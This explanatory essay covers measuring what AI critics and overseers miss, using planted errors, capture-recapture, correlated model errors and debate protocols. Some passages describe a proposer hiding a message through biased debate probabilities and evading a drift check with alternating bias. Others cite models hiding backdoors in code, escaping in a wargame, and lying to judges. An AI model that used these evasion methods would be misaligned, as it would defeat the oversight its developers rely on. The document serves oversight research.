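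Forfeits are riskier with a human judge than on a blockchain, where the referee checks one step and is assumed to get it right. Suppose the engineer wrongly rejects 10% of true objections and a critic loses its remaining quota after one failure. A critic whose first objection is true will then lose the rest of its quota 10% of the time. Dave eliminates a claim only after repeated losses, which suits a fallible judge better. But this helps only if the judge's mistakes are independent, because an engineer who misunderstands the rounding rule will reject the objection to step 700 every time.

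Someone also has to decide what happens to the payment change when time runs out. If it goes live by default, the coding model gains by prolonging the dispute. If it stays blocked, a critic can delay correct work by objecting repeatedly. Blocking is safer when an error would be expensive and hard to reverse, and the quota then limits how long a critic can delay the change.

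## Estimating which errors go uncaught

Suppose the deadline passes and the critic has not objected to the payment change. The change may be correct, or the critic may have skipped the trace or read it all without recognising an error. The engineer can't tell which of these happened from the lack of an objection.

When a critic raises no objection, how much that lowers the chance of an error depends on its catch rate, the share of errors it finds. Suppose one change in ten contains an error. If the critic catches 75% of errors and never objects to correct work, a change it doesn't object to has a 2.7% chance of containing an error, down from 10%. If the critic didn't check the change, or can't recognise this kind of error, the chance is still 10%.

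### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

TrueBit plants errors to give challengers a reason to check, but developers can also use planted errors to estimate how many errors challengers miss. If a developer plants 40 errors and the critic finds 30, the estimated catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 86%. If the critic also finds 12 real errors, the best estimate is that there are 12/0.75, or 16, real errors and the critic missed 4 of them. Across the confidence interval, the estimated number missed ranges from 2 to 8. Narrowing the interval to between 70% and 80% would take about 290 planted errors.

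A developer can use planted errors to find out why a critic is silent:

1. Prepare some errors that anyone who reads the trace would notice, and some as subtle as the ones the developer fears.
2. Put no more than one in each change, at a random position, and hide the list from the critic.
3. If the critic misses the obvious errors, it isn't reading the traces.
4. If it finds the obvious errors and misses the subtle ones, it is reading but lacks the skill.
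5. If it finds both, its silence on other changes is evidence that they contain no errors of these kinds.
6. Remove every planted error before the change goes live.

The limit of one planted error per change matters because models tend to stop after finding a few flaws. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Llama-3.3-70B found 94% of the security flaws in C files with one flaw each, but only 46% in files with nine. Planting errors densely would therefore make the critic look worse than it is, and a planted error could lead the critic to miss a real one in the same change.

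More seriously, planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. A developer can plant only errors it can think of, and a planted edit may stand out from the surrounding code. Real errors have already survived the proposer's own checks. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models hide backdoors in short programs. Each backdoor had to pass the program's original tests and produce a wrong output on one chosen input. They concede that many of the backdoors were obvious to people, and that real attacks can span several files.

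If the catch rate for real errors is 50% instead of 75%, the 12 errors found imply that 12 were missed, not 4. The developer can create better tests by taking past errors that passed review and were discovered later, and putting them back into similar code. At least one reviewer missed each of these errors. They still don't include errors that were never discovered.

### Comparing what two challengers find

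Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the size of an animal population. They mark the animals they catch, release them and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004), software engineers began using the method in 1992 to estimate how many faults their inspections had missed.

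Two challengers search the payment system separately. One finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second challenger found half of the flaws the first one found, so its 15 flaws should be about half of the total, which makes the total about 30 (20 × 15/10). The two lists contain 25 different flaws, so both challengers missed about 5.

This formula is unreliable when the lists share few flaws, so statisticians often use Chapman's version, which *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives as

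N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of flaws on both. Here N is 29.5. The 95% interval runs up to about 36, so anything from 0 to 11 flaws could remain unseen. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, recommend reporting an interval for this reason.

The calculation assumes that the challengers work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Software inspections don't fully meet these assumptions. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam found that this makes the estimates too low, and they proposed correcting the estimates with a factor based on past experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that no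 version of the method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

Most of the evaluations that Ahrefors and colleagues reviewed recommend a version that allows for some flaws being harder to find than others. In its simplest form, with k inspectors, it takes the number of distinct flaws found and adds (k − 1)/k times the number that only one inspector found. The two challengers found 25 distinct flaws, 15 of which only one of them found, so the estimate is 25 + 7.5, or 32.5 flaws in all.

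### Shared blind spots

Now suppose the two challengers are copies of the same model. They find 20 and 15 flaws as before, but 14 are on both lists. The simple formula estimates a total of 21.4 flaws, and the lists already contain 21 different ones, so the company would conclude it had found nearly everything. But these counts leave out any flaws that neither copy can recognise, and there could be 5 of those or 50. If the challengers have different specialities, their lists overlap little and the estimate comes out too high.

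Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two checkers miss the same error. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of all errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two critics each miss 20% of errors independently, they both miss the same 4%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.36, that rises to 9.8%. In a system with 100 flaws, each critic would then find 80, and about 70 of those would be found by both. Capture-recapture would give an estimate of 91 flaws in total. The critics would have found 90 between them, so the company would expect one more flaw when ten remain.

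The figure of 0.36 comes from the same study, which tested 15 open models on true and false claims. It is the average correlation between two models from the same family when the researchers read each model's verdict from its internal activations. For models from different families, the correlation was lower, at 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the activations, that share was slightly higher for models from different families than for models from the same family. A second model exposed only about 40% of the more accurate model's mistakes. The models judged short claims without reasoning first, so critics that work through a long trace may behave differently.

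By the same formula, using better critics can reduce the errors missed by both more than using a more diverse pair. If two critics each miss 20% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.36, both miss the same 9.8% of errors. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and lowering each critic's miss rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

Other studies find strongly correlated errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, so the problem may grow as critics improve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority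 vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

At least one of those 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Some of that is luck, because the questions were multiple-choice, but the result suggests that a judge should examine an objection even if only one critic raises it, instead of counting votes. Critics should also submit their objections before they see each other's. When Carro and colleagues had identical AI judges deliberate in groups, minority judges who started out right gave up their answers more often than those who started out wrong corrected theirs.

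Planted errors can reveal a shared blind spot that capture-recapture hides. If two critics each find 30 of 40 planted errors and their misses are independent, about 2.5 errors should be missed by both. If both miss the same 7, the correlation between their misses is 0.6, and the developer should not trust an estimate that treats the critics as independent.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no answer key. The developer shows each critic two opposite claims separately, such as "this step rounds up" and "this step rounds down". A critic that accepts both must be wrong about one, and if two critics accept both, they share an error. For models' ordinary answers, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of shared errors after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. It exposes nothing when both critics consistently accept the same false claim and reject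 its opposite.

### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

A developer about to release the coding model also wants to know how likely the next task is to produce a new kind of failure. The Good–Turing estimate of this probability is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests. If 1,000 test tasks produced eight kinds of failure once each, the estimate is 0.8%. Many one-off failures suggest that further testing would reveal new kinds.

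The estimate fluctuates, so a developer who recalculates it after every test and stops at the first reassuring figure will tend to stop too early. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, derive an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer recalculates it. Testing can end once the limit falls below a chosen threshold. The method counts only failures that the judge recognises, and the limit covers how often new kinds of failure occur, not how much damage they do. With a threshold of 0.1%, a million tasks could still include 1,000 failures of kinds that testing never revealed.

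### Which errors the roles favour

A single catch rate can mislead because the division of roles helps with some errors much more than others.

| Kind of error | Example in the payment change | How to estimate what challengers miss |
|---|---|---|
| Local and checkable | Step 700 rounds down | Plant similar errors |
| Spread over many steps | Each step is a hundredth of a cent too low, and the total is ten cents too low | Compare the result with a separate calculation |
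| Omission | Nothing stops the system from charging a customer twice | Delete required parts from correct changes |
| Matter of judgement | The rounding rule is unfair to some customers | Have several judges rule separately |
| Outside the bounty's scope | A supplier's software has a flaw | Pay for a search outside the scope |

The proposer and challenger roles work best on local errors, which the judge can check in a minute. These errors are also the easiest to plant deliberately, so a catch rate measured on them probably overstates the rate for other errors.

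When an error is spread over many steps, each step may be within the permitted tolerance. A challenger that has to name a wrong step then loses, even if it has detected that the total is wrong. An obfuscated argument is even harder to challenge, because nobody can locate its flaw. Letting the challenger dispute the total, or a long stretch of steps, helps only if the judge is able to check that much.

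When a proposer omits something, the challenger has no faulty line to point to and has to think of what should be there. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with a code scanner from the security company Snyk. The model reported every flaw that let an attacker slip commands into a database query, but only 8% of the missing limits on resource use and none of the missing protections against forged requests. It did catch every missing check on where a message came from, so the pattern isn't perfect. Snyk's scanner defined the list of flaws, so the test measured agreement with a product Snyk sells. A developer can turn many omissions into local errors by making the proposer list each requirement and the step that meets it. A missing protection then shows up as an empty or false entry.

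Matters of judgement have no answer key. If a critic persuades the engineer that a rounding rule is unfair, it may have found a real problem or may just share the engineer's taste. If several judges rule separately and disagree, the developer at least learns that a single judge's verdict is weak evidence.

A bounty's rules can lead every researcher to miss the same flaws. If the bounty pays nothing for flaws in a supplier's software, few people will look for them, and those who notice one may not report it. Capture-recapture then estimates only the number of flaws that researchers had a reason to report. To learn about the rest, the company has to hire someone to look for flaws the bounty doesn't pay for.

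### True statements that serve another aim

Sometimes the challenger has no false statement to attack. In an example from Holland and colleagues, a debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. The proposer correctly argues that it is, but also tries to convince the judge that neglected maintenance caused the damage. To do this, it picks true facts that both show the bridge is unsafe and point to poor maintenance. The proposer wins the debate, and the judge also accepts its explanation of the damage, which nobody tested.

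Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for doubly-efficient debate, in which the proposer states a probability for each uncertain step and a random draw turns it into a definite entry. The hidden message, Q, is either +1 or −1. At each step the proposer adds ΔQ to its honest estimate, where Δ is small. If Δ is below 1/(16d), an honest challenger will almost never object, and the proposer wins about as often as it would without the bias. But the bias shifts the entries slightly in one direction, and that direction reveals Q.

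The information the judge could extract grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of steps, until there is little left to reveal. When K is 1, d is 150 and the bias must be below 1/2,400. If each of 1,024 steps is otherwise an even chance, someone who counts the "yes" entries would guess Q correctly only about 51% of the time. With a bias of three percentage points, the guess would be right 97% of the time. At 1/2,400, reaching 97% would take about 5.3 million steps. The strict tolerance in the proof therefore leaves almost no room for a hidden message in a trace as short as the payment change, but a developer who loosens it to save human judgements makes room for one.

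The proposed remedy lets the challenger object to drift as well as to a single step. A drift objection claims that the proposer's probabilities have leaned in one direction over the last W steps. Because honest errors mostly cancel out over many steps while a steady bias adds up, a window of 100 steps can expose a bias about a tenth the size of the smallest one that a single step can expose. Holland and colleagues prove that, when the claim is true, an unbiased proposer wins at least three times in five, while one with a bias large enough for the window to expose wins at most once in 150.

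This protection requires the judge to re-estimate every probability in the window. By the constants in the proof, a window of 100 steps takes about 4 billion human judgements when K is 1, compared with 20 million for an ordinary dispute. A proposer could also evade the check by adding the bias at odd steps and subtracting it at even ones, because the average would stay near zero while the pattern still carried the message. Holland and colleagues say that their guarantee covers only the strategy they studied.

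The drift check doesn't help with the bridge either, because every fact the proposer states is exact. In that case, the judge needs a challenger that can name the relevant facts the proposer left out and is rewarded for doing so even when the verdict is correct.

### When the proposer outgrows its overseer

A catch rate measured against today's coding model may not hold for its successor. Engels and colleagues tried to predict how oversight fares as the gap in ability grows between the overseer and the model it oversees. They used Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A player with a 400-point lead should win about 91% of the time. They took each model's general ability from a public leaderboard, then gave each model separate ratings as an overseer and as an adversary in four games.

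They also considered chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every link has to hold, so three links that each hold 90% of the time succeed together only 73% of the time. For a total gap of 400 points, with the best number of links, they estimated these success rates:

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
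| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the others only because random guessing is right half the time, and the judge, at 51.7%, barely beats that. More hopefully, stronger models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge, so improving the judge may help even against strong debaters.

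These percentages are extrapolations. The models in the study spanned only 274 points on the leaderboard, so no pair was 400 points apart. The debates used 20 questions from each of four datasets, and the models played dishonest roles on instruction.

Later experiments suggest that the gap in general ability between debater and judge doesn't, by itself, reliably predict whether debate will help the judge. In tests by Elasky and colleagues, the larger Qwen debater and the gpt-oss debater each solved about 9 percentage points more problems than their judges, but debate clearly helped only the judge paired with Qwen. The Gemini debater led its judge by 50 percentage points, yet debate helped that judge no more than it helped Qwen's. In a study by Carro and colleagues, people and the small model Gemma-3-4B were both far weaker than the debaters, but debate made people more accurate and Gemma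 less accurate. Jiang and colleagues found that debate trailed their cooperative method by 6.3 points with the weakest judge, although it did better with stronger judges.

A developer therefore can't read the catch rate off a leaderboard, and has to plant errors again whenever the proposer, critic or judge changes.

### How much a lie would earn

Catch rates show what challengers miss, but not whether a proposer would gain by making a false claim. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues measure this with the agent score difference, which compares how well an agent scores when arguing for the truth and when arguing for a falsehood. A negative difference means that the agent scores better by arguing for the falsehood.

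In their trial they used a version of the score that runs from −2 to 2, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

| Arrangement | Average agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge decides alone | 1.24 |
| Judge hears one argument and asks no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Letting the judge question a lone adviser greatly reduced the reward for honesty, apparently because the adviser could talk the judge out of correct doubts. In debate, the reward for honesty was larger for more persuasive models. The trial was small, and the models were told to lie, so their lies may not resemble those of a model with its own reasons to deceive.

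An average can also hide the cases that matter most. If honesty scores 1.4 on 99 questions and −1 on the last, the average is still 1.38, but a proposer that can recognise the last question will lie on it. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst scores as well. For the payment system, the developer could calculate the difference separately for each kind of flaw, such as rounding errors or missing protections, and put more effort into checking the kinds where a false claim earns nearly as much as a true one.
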